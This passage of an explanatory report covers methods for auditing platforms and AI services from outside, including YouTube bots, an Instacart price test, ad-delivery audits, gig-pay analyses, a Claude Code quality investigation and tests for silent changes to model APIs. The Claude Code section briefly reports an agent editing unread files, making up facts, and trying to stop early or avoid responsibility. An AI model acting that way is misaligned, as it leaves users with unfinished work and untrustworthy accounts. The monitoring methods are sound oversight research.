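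For each history, four bots logged in to separate accounts and watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then kept copying the real person for another 60 videos. The second always took the top video in the sidebar, the third took a random one from the sidebar, and the fourth took a random one from the homepage. The researchers repeated this two or three times for most histories, since YouTube's recommendations are partly random.

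The researchers gave every video a partisan score based on its channel, where zero is average and far-right begins at 0.16. For centrist histories, the four bots watched similar material. For far-right histories, the three bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers. In a regression, the baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for a random sidebar video and 0.047 for the homepage. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened it by 0.002 or 0.003, so 20 of them would add about 0.04 to 0.06. The recommendations did not become more partisan as the bots watched more of them. But individual results varied widely, and the regression explained only 3% to 7% of the variation in the gap.

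A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing habits change. Bots with a far-right history switched to copying a centrist viewer. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist ones, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. Watching 120 far-right videos before the switch, instead of 30, slowed the adjustment on the homepage but not in the sidebar. Such direct evidence of how the policy depends on h, the user's history, is very hard to get from donated records because real people seldom change their habits so abruptly.

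The natural objection to using bots is that people don't choose at random from a sidebar of 30 videos. Someone with far-right views may pick the most extreme video every time, and the average video in the sidebar is little help in predicting where that leads. The bots also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, which might have affected how YouTube responded, although Hosseinmardi and colleagues doubt that it did.

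The bot that copied a person played videos meant to represent the user's own choices, but the user had made those choices on YouTube in 2021 and 2022, with YouTube's recommendations on the screen. Some of what the study counts as preference may therefore be the result of earlier recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that users' preferences play the dominant role, but they showed only that a far-right viewer who began to follow the recommendations blindly in early 2023 would, on average, have moved toward the center. This is still good evidence against the simplest version of the suspicion, that the recommendations pull a passive viewer to the extremes. It applies only to desktop viewing after YouTube's 2019 changes, which the company said had greatly reduced the watching of borderline content.

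### Many people asking at the same time

Prices are easier to study than feeds because an auditor can tell everyone what to ask for. In September 2025, Consumer Reports, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the news organization More Perfect Union did this with Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. Volunteers joined a video call, opened Instacart, chose the same store and put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts. They took screenshots of the prices without buying anything. Because the items, store and time were the same for everyone, any difference in price had to come from something about the account or from Instacart.

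According to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), 437 people took part in five tests at three Safeway and two Target stores. The researchers could use 193 submissions. Many of the others lacked a screenshot or showed the wrong size of a product. Fourteen of the 193 people did the test together in a conference room in Washington, which ruled out their location as an explanation. Their results were similar to everyone else's.

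About 74% of the items had more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Washington Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. Among items whose price varied, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Totals for the same basket varied by about 7%.

Shoppers fell into a few groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. At a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly all shoppers belonged to one of seven groups. About a quarter had the cheapest basket, at $81.24, and 5% had the most expensive, at $86.78. Prices that changed with demand from minute to minute would be unlikely to produce such consistent groups. The groups look like the arms of an experiment, which are part of the hidden context c.

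Instacart confirmed that it ran price tests. It said that ten retailers used them and that it assigned customers to test groups at random, without using personal or demographic data. It also acknowledged setting its own markups on Target's prices, which it copied from Target's public listings. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart.

The test therefore showed that the experiments existed, but not how Instacart assigned people to groups. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and, for the Target shoppers, past use of Instacart. They found only small differences that could easily be due to chance. If basket totals have a standard deviation of about 3%, comparing two equal groups drawn from 193 people gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.2%. If one group has only 20 people, the difference must be about 2% to have the same chance of being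 detected. So a large markup for women or for older people is unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also couldn't check traits they hadn't asked about, such as what a customer usually buys.

*Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a presentation by two of the investigators, contrasts Instacart's statement with patents that describe grouping customers by age, income and purchase history. Instacart replied that patents use broad language to keep options open. A patent is evidence of what a company considered doing, so it justifies looking further but is weak evidence about these particular tests.

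A shopper with the cheapest basket had the highest price for peanut butter and baby carrots, which fits Instacart's account rather well. A company that wanted to charge certain people more would presumably raise their prices on everything, while an experimenter would mix high and low prices to measure the effect of each. Instacart's website had described its tests as an "orthogonal array", a standard way of mixing conditions in an experiment.

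The best-known figure from the test is that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of its estimated grocery bill. That is the gap between always getting the most expensive basket and always getting the cheapest. If Instacart reassigned shoppers to price groups each time, a family's higher and lower prices would largely cancel out. Gardner and Gedye also contrast Instacart's claim that most customers see the standard price with the finding that 92% of shoppers at one Seattle store saw a total above the lowest. Both can be true, because the standard price need not be the lowest. In that store, 62% of shoppers saw the top price for a box of crackers, $4.89, and if that was the standard price, the other 38% were getting a discount.

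The investigators published on December 9, 2025. On December 17, Reuters reported that the FTC had begun to investigate, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. On December 22, Instacart announced that it was ending all tests of item prices, so that families buying the same things from the same store at the same time would see the same prices. It still lets retailers and brands test discounts and promotions on different customers. In January 2026, New York's attorney general asked Instacart for details of its pricing.

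Regulators have since taken up the question the volunteers couldn't answer. A proposed FTC policy would require businesses to disclose personalized pricing and the types of data behind it (PBS, *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*). On October 28, 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices and pay (FTC, 2026). Instacart is one of them, and each company has 45 days from receiving its order to document the inputs it uses (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*).

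Outsiders could have asked the same volunteers to repeat the test a week later to see whether they stayed in their groups. An auditor could then use sock puppets that differ only in their past purchases to test whether that trait affects their grouping.

### Feeds assigned by chance

Another way to control for users' tastes is to assign each person one of two feeds at random. Football fans then end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, and so do people with any other taste, including tastes nobody recorded.

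In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts in time order, and asked them to keep that setting for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased their activity on X and moved some of their political views to the right. They became about five percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize. Switching had no significant effect on which party they identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

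Switching the algorithm off did not have a comparable opposite effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists. People who went back to the chronological feed still followed those activists, so the algorithm still had some influence on what they saw. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had only switched the algorithm off, and found no effect on political attitudes.

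This matters for every design that treats users' behavior as a given. On X, the algorithm had influenced which accounts users followed, so a list of followed accounts reflects that influence as well as the user's own choices. The difficulty with the copying bots on YouTube can therefore arise in practice.

Researchers can also change the order of a feed themselves. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension that intercepted the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. The extension showed some participants fewer of these posts and others more, while control groups kept their usual feeds. Seeing fewer of the posts made people feel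 warmer toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel colder by about as much.

Piccardi and colleagues had the considerable advantage of not needing X's help. But they replaced part of X's ranking with their own, so their result shows how hostile posts affect people, not how often X's own policy promotes such posts. Gauthier and colleagues came closer to measuring X's policy, because they compared X's real algorithm with a simple alternative. But they tested the algorithm as a whole, so they couldn't determine which part of the ranking code favored conservative posts.

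### Pairs of ads

When an ad reaches more men than women, rival advertisers may have bid more for women, or fewer women may have been online. An auditor can rule out both explanations by buying two ads with the same target audience, budget and timing, and comparing who sees each one.

The two ads might be for a job that mostly men do and a job that mostly women do. Suppose women make up 35% of the people who see the first ad and 50% of those who see the second. If women were expensive or offline, that would have lowered both figures. The auditor therefore ignores the levels and looks at the difference:

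D = s₂ − s₁

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of each ad's viewers who belong to the group in question. Here D is 15 percentage points, and the platform's different treatment of the two ads is the likely source.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues introduced this method in 2019 and found that Facebook's delivery of job and housing ads was skewed by race and gender, even when the advertiser had targeted everyone equally. Their findings were a starting point for a US Justice Department lawsuit against Meta, Facebook's owner, which agreed in a 2022 settlement to adjust its delivery of such ads. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) describes the method as the only known way to isolate the delivery algorithm's role from outside. It costs only about $50 per ad.

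Users' behavior can still affect who sees an ad. If the first women to see it ignore it, the platform may respond by showing it to fewer women. The platform still causes the skew, in the sense that its software reacted to those women's behavior, but the auditor can't claim that the software treated women differently from the start.

### How guessed race can hide a skew

Auditors who study race need to know who is Black and who is white, and platforms don't report this. A few US states list race in their public voter records, so auditors can build an audience from those. Elsewhere they usually use a method called BISG, which estimates the probability of each race from a person's surname and neighborhood.

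Imana and colleagues worked out how wrong guesses about race affect a paired-ad audit. They took error rates from North Carolina's voter records, where they could compare the guesses with the recorded race. Only about half of the people BISG labeled Black with a probability above 50% were Black, and 14% of those it labeled white were Black.

In the main example, an auditor targets 30,000 people, half labeled Black and half white. A neutral ad reaches 6.5% of everyone. The platform shows the other ad to Black people 13% less often than the neutral ad, and to everyone else 13% more often. The auditor calls the result significant if the test statistic, z, is above 1.64.

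| | Race known | Race guessed | Guesses corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black share of viewers, skewed ad | 848 of 1,950 (43.5%) | 976 of 2,041 (47.8%) | 544 of 1,973 (27.6%) |
| Black share of viewers, neutral ad | 975 of 1,950 (50.0%) | 975 of 1,950 (50.0%) | 625 of 1,890 (33.1%) |
| Difference, D | 6.5 points | 2.2 points | 5.5 points |
| z | 4.07 | 1.39 | 3.73 |

The skew nearly vanishes when race is guessed. Half of the people labeled Black are not Black, so the platform's extra deliveries to that half offset the deliveries it withholds from the other half. The group sees the skewed ad 976 times and the neutral one 975 times. Imana and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, guessing always shrinks a skew and never creates one. An auditor can therefore take seriously a skew found with guessed race, but may also miss one that exists.

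Their correction works backward from the counts. Let u be the number of people targeted in each labeled group, p the share of those labeled Black who are not, and q the share of those labeled white who are Black. If R is the normal delivery rate and S is the platform's multiplier for Black people, with 2 − S for everyone else, the expected numbers of viewers labeled Black and labeled white are

n₁ = u × R × [S(1 − p) + (2 − S)p]

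n₂ = u × R × [Sq + (2 − S)(1 − q)]

The auditor knows everything in these two equations except R and S, and can solve for both. The auditor can then use S to estimate how many Black and white people actually saw each ad. The last column of the table shows these estimates.

The corrected gap of 5.5 points is a much better estimate of the skew than 2.2. (It is smaller than 6.5 because the audience turned out to be only a third Black.) The corrected z of 3.73 is harder to accept. If the platform had no skew, chance alone would produce guessed counts this uneven in about 8% of audits. The correction is calculated from those same counts, so it can't turn them into a result that chance would produce once in 10,000 audits. The z is too high because the correction enlarges the random error along with the gap, but the z was calculated as if the error had stayed the same size. A rough calculation with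 these error rates suggests that auditors who applied the usual 5% test to corrected counts would report a skew in about a quarter of the audits where none existed.

Imana and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out the variance of the errors, and they tested it only on simulated ads. Until the method includes that variance, an auditor can use the uncorrected numbers to decide whether a skew exists and the corrected numbers to estimate its size.

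Better guesses and larger audiences are safer remedies. With 30,000 people, an auditor who ignored the errors missed skews with S between 0.85 and 0.95. When the auditor kept only people whose race BISG predicted with a probability of at least 90%, the range of missed skews narrowed to between 0.92 and 0.95. This means discarding everyone whose name and address leave their race ambiguous, so the auditor needs a longer list to start from.

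### Choosing a design

A reasonable rule is to identify the user choice that could best explain the result and pick a design that rules it out. For prices, that choice is usually what people asked for and when, so a simultaneous test is enough. For feeds, it is what people clicked on, which requires either bots with identical histories or random assignment. Bots are better for learning how the system responds to a given history, while random assignment is better for learning how the system affects people. Paired ads are suitable when the auditor can become a customer of the platform.

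| Design | What it can show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Copying bots | How recommendations respond to a given history | The platform spots the bots; they choose videos in a way no person would |
| Simultaneous requests | Whether identical requests get different results | A price changes during the test; nobody recorded the trait that matters |
| Randomized feeds | What a ranking does to users | More people drop out of one group than the other, or they switch back to their old feed |
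| Paired ads | Whether the platform steers an ad toward one group | The ads differ in wording or pictures as well as subject; wrong guesses about race hide a skew |

The simultaneous test is the better first step when money is short. It took each Instacart volunteer about an hour, and it can show whether there is any difference worth explaining before the auditor builds 100 accounts to explain it. Feeds have no equally cheap first step, because two people who open the same app at the same moment have different histories.

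## Detecting that the rule has changed

Everyone in the Instacart test asked for the same goods at the same time. Records from before and after a suspected rule change are harder to compare because the users' tasks, or the people supplying the records, may also have changed. The company may have introduced the new rule to some users months before others, or changed several things at once.

A change in the mix of tasks can move an average even if the rule stays the same, as in the example of the chatbot that received more medical questions. It can also hide a pay cut. Suppose a delivery app pays $10 for a small order and $20 for a large one, and half the orders are large, so the average is $15. The app then cuts $1 from every order, but large orders grow to 70%. The new average is 0.3 × $9 + 0.7 × $19 = $16, which is $1 higher than before even though every order pays $1 less.

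In general, let q₁(x) and q₂(x) be the share of task x before and after, and let r₁(x) and r₂(x) be the average result for that task. Then

change in the average = Σ q₂(x) × [r₂(x) − r₁(x)] + Σ [q₂(x) − q₁(x)] × r₁(x)

The first sum, −$1, is the effect of the new rule. The second, +$2, is the effect of the new mix of tasks. To separate them, the auditor has to know what result each rule would give for the same task.

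### Shipt: new pay against the old formula

Shipt, a grocery delivery service owned by Target, used to pay its workers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value. In 2020 it began replacing this formula with an undisclosed algorithm, V2, which the company said reflected the effort an order took. Many workers thought they were earning less. Organizers collected screenshots of workers' pay histories, and Dana Calacci, then an MIT doctoral student, built a texting bot that read the figures from them.

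Because the old formula was public, the auditors could calculate what each V2 order would have paid under it:

difference = actual pay − (5 + 0.075 × order value)

A $100 order would have paid $12.50 under the old formula, so a worker who got $11 lost $1.50. Both amounts are for the same order, so changed tasks can't explain the difference. The Shipt app didn't show which rule had set a payment, so the auditors counted every order whose pay didn't match the formula as a V2 order.

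The first analysis, in October 2020, used 6,503 records from 213 workers, according to Gizmodo's *Shipt’s ‘Effort-Based’ Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows*. A write-up from the MIT Media Lab reported that 41% of the workers were earning an average of 11% less per order, although V2 paid about $0.99 more per order across the whole sample. For a later analysis in *Bargaining With the Black-Box*, Calacci and Pentland (2022) removed records that the bot had probably misread and workers with fewer than ten orders, leaving 140 workers and 5,271 orders, 3,119 of them under V2. Average pay was up $0.57 per order, but about 42% of the workers had taken a cut, and half of those had lost at least 10%.

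Shipt had said that some orders would pay more and others less while average base pay stayed consistent, and the audit largely supports this. Molly Snyder, its chief communications officer, told Gizmodo that V2 took better account of things like driving time, busy periods and the number of products, and that workers saw a guaranteed minimum before accepting an order. Both of her statements are compatible with a pay cut for two in five workers.

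The audit gives weaker evidence on why those workers earned less under V2. Calacci and Pentland found that they earned less week after week, and took this as a sign that the algorithm penalized certain people. But they had sorted the workers by their results over those same weeks, which would produce a similar pattern even if the badly paid orders had gone to workers at random. Sorting workers by their August orders and then checking their September orders would have been a better test.

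Shipt also introduced V2 unevenly. Some workers were on it by February, others were still on the old formula in mid-October, and a few went back and forth. In a pooled average, a sudden change that reaches people on different dates looks like a slow drift. Calculating the difference for each order avoids this problem.

A change in who is in the pool can look like a change in the rule. By early October, 60% of workers had earned less under V2 in the previous week, and the researchers suspected that Shipt was gradually lowering pay. That is possible, but V2 had just reached new towns, and workers there may have had the kinds of orders on which it paid less. Publicity about pay cuts may also have encouraged more of the people who had lost money to send in screenshots. Following the same workers from August to October would have helped rule out both explanations.

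### Uber: everyone changes at about the same time

Uber's UK drivers used to get a fixed share of a fare based on time and distance, with Uber keeping 20% and later 25%. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and had extended it across the country by that summer. It now calculates the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using factors it doesn't fully disclose.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Oxford researchers, examined how Uber drivers' pay changed. With the nonprofit Worker Info Exchange, 258 drivers used their right of access to obtain their Uber records, which cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The table shows average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, before fuel and other costs.

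| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting time spent waiting for a trip | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Counting only trips and driving to pickups | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Dividing the first row by the second suggests that drivers were busy for about 60% of their working time before the change and 53% after it. Longer waits therefore account for roughly four-fifths of the loss. The new pricing may have caused the longer waits, but so may an influx of new drivers, which drivers in the study had complained about.

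To account for changes in who was driving, Binns and colleagues also followed 114 drivers who had worked throughout the two years around the rule change. These drivers' average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, and 93 of them were worse off. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than in the whole pool, although pay fell 8% for these drivers and 14% for the pool. They mention adjusting only the pool's figures for inflation, so the 114 drivers' real loss may have been larger than these figures suggest.

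A panel can't rule out causes that affected every driver at once. If more drivers were competing for trips in 2023, all 114 faced that competition, and a panel of 1,000 wouldn't have helped. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand, traffic, the number of drivers or drivers' own behavior.

The months when London had dynamic pricing and other cities didn't could have provided a comparison:

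effect = (London after − London before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)

If hourly pay fell by £3 in London and by £2 in a city still on the old system, only £1 of London's fall would count as the effect of the new pricing. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that pay in both places would have changed by the same amount without the new pricing. It also requires the date of the change in each city, which Uber hadn't officially announced.

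The clearest evidence of a new rule is that Uber's share of individual fares, previously a flat 25%, began to vary from trip to trip. On some trips Uber kept more than half, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. A shift in demand can't make a fixed percentage vary. Uber's average share was still 25%, but the median rose to 29%, and Uber tended to keep a larger share of more expensive fares.

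Uber said it did "not recognise the figures" and that some claims were "totally false", according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. It also said its average share had been stable for several years. The study's average supports this, but drivers can get a worse deal on most trips even when the average is stable.

Another test in the study is less convincing than it looks. Binns and colleagues had no exact formula for repricing every trip, so they trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from over 60 of its features, then tested each model on other years. They scored the models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. They concluded that dynamic pricing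 had made drivers' old knowledge unreliable.

Yet the same table shows that models trained on data from 2017 and 2019 scored 0.83 on trips from 2024. If models from before the change could still predict pay that well, the new rule can't have been so different for most trips. A score of −54 means that some predictions were wildly wrong, which can happen when a field in the data changes its meaning. The passenger fare field changed its meaning in Uber's exports in February 2022, so an auditor should check for such changes before attributing the errors to a new pay rule.

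### Claude Code: what the logs showed

In the spring of 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Claude Code lets a Claude model read files, edit them and run commands on a user's computer. It saves a log of each session, so its users have unusually complete records.

The most detailed complaint was *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (single actions, such as opening or changing a file). Claude wrote the text of this analysis. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits Stella Laurenzo with publishing it on GitHub.

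Between January 30 and February 12, Claude read 6.6 files per edit. The figure fell to 2.8 over the next three and a half weeks and to 2.0 between March 8 and 23. The share of edits to files that Claude hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Users' rising expectations don't directly change how many files Claude reads, though they may explain why the user interrupted it more often. Users can easily misjudge quality as their expectations rise, an explanation Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* discussed at the time.

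Until early March, the logs also contained Claude's reasoning, the text that a model writes to itself before it acts. After the text disappeared, each block of reasoning still carried a signature, a string of characters whose length had correlated closely with that of the text (0.97 over 7,146 blocks). benvanik used the signatures to estimate that the median block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of that month, a fall of 67%.

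The audit linked the decline in quality to the hiding of the reasoning text, which disappeared between March 5 and 12. Someone independently reported a drop in quality on March 8, the first day that more than half of the text was missing.

### Anthropic's explanation

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. He said that hiding the reasoning changed only the display and had no effect on how much Claude reasoned. For the drop in February, he pointed to two other changes. On February 9, with the launch of the model Opus 4.6, Anthropic had made "adaptive thinking" the default, which lets the model decide how long to reason. On March 3 it had lowered the default effort setting to medium, which he said gave most users a better balance of intelligence, speed and cost. (The second change came too late to explain anything in February.)

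The company published a fuller account on April 23. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

- **Lower effort.** From March 4 to April 7, Claude Code used medium effort unless the user chose otherwise.
- **A caching bug.** From March 26, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. It instead kept deleting it on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
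- **A prompt change.** From April 16 to 20, the system prompt told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance.

The table puts this account beside the logs. Weekly figures start on the date given.

| Date | In the logs | What Anthropic says it changed |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 8 | Median reasoning about 2,200 characters | No relevant change reported |
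| February 9 | 5.2 reads per edit that week, 2.8 in the week of February 16 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default |
| Late February | Median reasoning about 720 characters | No relevant change reported |
| March 3–4 | 2.5 reads per edit in the week of March 2; reasoning about 560 characters | Default effort lowered |
| March 5–12 | Reasoning text disappears; estimated length afterward about 600 characters | Display change only |
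| March 26 | 1.6 reads per edit in the week of March 30; logs end on April 1 | Caching bug introduced |
| April 16 | No logs | Prompt change |

The audit correctly reported that Claude Code's behavior had changed, and its hypothesis of reduced reasoning was justified. Willison (2026) also concluded from Anthropic's account that the complaints had a real basis, but in the software around the models, not the models themselves. This mattered to users. Fortune (2026) reported that some had felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's first response.

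But the audit was probably wrong about the hidden text. By its own estimate, the median block had about 560 characters just before the text began to disappear and 600 after it was gone. If hiding the reasoning had shortened it, the median should have fallen. The two events happened at about the same time because Anthropic lowered the default effort in the same week.

The audit also suggested that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. Its evidence was that the ratio of typical signature length in the highest hour to that in the lowest had risen from 2.6 to 8.8. However, the 8.8 figure depends on 13 blocks from around one in the morning. Without the two hours that had 50 blocks or fewer, the ratio falls back to 2.6. Anthropic told Axios that the change in effort had nothing to do with a shortage of computing power.

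### The unexplained drop in February

The published account doesn't explain most of the decline in these logs, because reads per edit had already fallen from 6.6 to 2.8 by the week of February 16, two weeks before the first of the three changes. That drop was more than four-fifths of the total decline to 2.0.

Adaptive thinking is the obvious candidate, since it was introduced at the right time and directly affects reasoning. Anthropic's documentation, *Steering thinking*, says that the model judges for each request whether reasoning would improve the answer, and sometimes skips it. The typical thinking block can therefore get shorter without anyone reducing the thinking budget.

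The programmer the logs came from replied to bcherny that the problem persisted with adaptive thinking disabled and effort at its maximum. Neither default could explain the drop if those settings had been in place since early February, but the programmer didn't give a date for them. The programmer also estimated that reasoning had fallen to about a tenth of its former depth, while the audit's estimate was about a quarter.

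Another user sent Anthropic five transcripts. Cherny, commenting later as bcherny, wrote that these sessions had used high effort throughout, so the lower default wasn't to blame. Claude had made up facts on turns with no reasoning and had been correct on turns with deep reasoning. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allowing too little reasoning on some turns and suggested turning it off. The user tried this and still reported poor results, though someone else in the thread said it had made a huge difference.

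Anthropic's published account doesn't mention adaptive thinking. The company may have investigated and found nothing wrong, or it may have treated the February change as a design choice rather than a fault. Its account is therefore good evidence about three faults, but it doesn't establish that they were the only causes of the decline.

### Other explanations for the same logs

The decline in February may also have had little to do with Anthropic. All the logs came from one programmer's work on four projects. Most of the January logs were missing because Claude had deleted them, so the "good" period was only two weeks long. The published percentages imply that this period contained about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 between March 8 and 23.

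Reads per edit can vary widely without any change in the rule. Exploring unfamiliar code takes more reading than finishing a feature. The ratio was 21.8 in the week of January 26, for which only the last days had logs, and 6.3 the next week. This 71% fall happened entirely within the good period and was as large as the decline the audit was meant to explain.

The programmer also changed how they worked, running one to three sessions at once in February and five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. By the audit's count, requests to Claude rose 80-fold, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. The February count can't be complete, because the programmer sent 5,608 prompts that month and each should have produced at least one request, but the increase was probably still large. People supervise each session less when ten are running. In addition, a quarter of the March requests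 came from agents that other agents had started.

Opus 4.6 also arrived in February, so the good period may include work by an older model. The audit doesn't break its results down by model. It reports 173 attempts by Claude to stop early or avoid responsibility after March 8 and none before. These counts came from a script that blocked certain phrases. The programmer wrote the script in response to such incidents, so the zero may only mean that it wasn't running yet. Searching the older logs for the same phrases would have given a fair comparison.

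A pool of logs from many users could have dealt with some of these problems. The lower default affected only people who hadn't chosen an effort level, and the caching bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. An auditor could therefore compare four kinds of session from early April:

| | Never idle for an hour | Idle for over an hour |
|---|---|---|
| User had set high effort | Neither fault | Caching bug |
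| Default effort | Lower effort | Both faults |

If quality were poor even in the top left cell, the auditor would have to look for another cause, such as adaptive thinking. The comparison works only if the records include the user's settings and the time of every message. Users who choose high effort may also have harder tasks, so the auditor should compare each user's sessions with that user's earlier ones.

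Logs from after the fixes would have helped too, but the published logs end on April 1. If a lower default caused the decline, reads per edit should have recovered when Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7. A recovery then would have supported that explanation, because few unrelated changes would start and stop on the same days as the suspected cause.

### Giving the agent the same task again

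An auditor can avoid most of these confounds by choosing a task in advance and repeating it exactly. For Claude Code, the task could be to fix a known bug in a small set of files, which the auditor restores to their original state before each run. The auditor leaves the settings at their defaults and records whether Claude reads the relevant file before first editing it.

If the true rate of editing without reading had risen from 6.2% to 33.7%, about 30 runs on each date would have given an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the 3% drop from the prompt change meant that Claude solved 67% of tasks instead of 70%, the auditor would need about 3,750 runs on each date for the same chance of detecting it. This helps explain why neither users nor Anthropic noticed the drop quickly.

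*AgentProv* (2026) turns this idea into a formal test for services that resell access to AI models. It gives an agent fixed situations and records which tool the agent chooses in each. The test statistic is the squared distance between two sets of frequencies:

T = Σ (f₁ − f₂)²

where f₁ and f₂ are the frequencies of the same choice in the reference and in the service under test. Suppose that in one situation the reference reads a file 70% of the time, searches 20% and edits 10%, and the service reads 50%, searches 20% and edits 30%. Then T = 0.2² + 0² + 0.2² = 0.08. The situations are identical, so a large T can't come from the user having moved to a different project.

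A fixed task can still miss a change that depends on something the auditor didn't include. No short task would have revealed the caching bug, because it appeared only after a session had sat idle for an hour. Anthropic's internal tests also missed it, partly for this reason.

### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

Auditors who care only about the model behind an API can make a more general comparison. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) send the same prompts to the API and to a trusted reference, then test whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. The reference can be a copy the auditor runs, if the model's weights are public, or answers the auditor saved earlier from the same API, if the model is closed.

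Their test measures how alike two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they match. With k for that count, the distance between the two sources is

average k within the reference + average k within the API − 2 × average k between them

If the API serves the same model, an answer from the API should resemble a reference answer as much as two reference answers resemble each other, and the distance should be about zero. If two answers from the same source match in 12 places, but two from different sources match in only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To check whether chance could produce a distance that large, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sources many times and recalculate the distance each time.

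With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect various alterations, including watermarking and quantization (storing a model's weights less precisely to save money), at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the published weights. At the 1% false-alarm rate they used for these tests, chance alone would flag fewer than one of the 31 services on average.

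A difference doesn't always mean the service is worse. On a programming test, the statistical distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that even a reputable provider's copy of a model could look quite different from the reference because it ran on different software. In its experiments, the test also caught quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. An auditor can avoid constant software differences by using the API's own earlier answers as the reference, but a software update could still set off the test.

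*DiFR* (2025) describes another method, which takes one answer per prompt from the API and about 100 from a copy of the model that the auditor runs. It then ranks the API's answer among the copy's answers by the probability the copy assigns to each. If both are the same model, every rank should be equally common. This requires few paid queries, but the auditor needs the model's weights, so the method won't work for Claude or ChatGPT.

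### Cheap enough to run every hour

Dating a change requires frequent checks, so the cost of each one matters. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that some APIs report for each token, or piece of a word. One token per query is enough, so hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. The researchers monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked providers about some earlier suspected changes, two companies declined to share details, so the true number of changes is unknown.

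Many APIs don't report probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the output. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied to come first, because a tiny change to the model can break the tie. If one token leads by δ in the model's internal scores, the model picks it over the other with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−δ/T))

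where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. In an exact tie, each token has a 50% chance. If an update gives one of them a lead of 0.05, its chance rises to only 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99% at 0.01. An auditor who used to get both tokens will suddenly get almost nothing but one.

A check uses five such prompts and sends each one three times. A prompt that is still tied will give the same token all three times in a quarter of checks, so a single prompt is unreliable. If the prompts are independent, all five will do so in only about one in 1,000 checks.

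Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on models they had slightly altered. It scored 0.90 on the scale that Goyal and colleagues used for their probes, where guessing scores 0.5. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. A version of the 2024 test scored 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. The new method could also detect a single step of additional training most of the time.

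The method detected eight lasting changes in daily checks of 53 commercial services over 23 days. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. The method doesn't show what changed or whether users would notice. It also failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the auditor couldn't see the first token.

None of these tests would have caught the faults in Claude Code if the auditor had run them on Anthropic's API. Anthropic says the API was unaffected because the faults were in the default effort, the session history and the system prompt.

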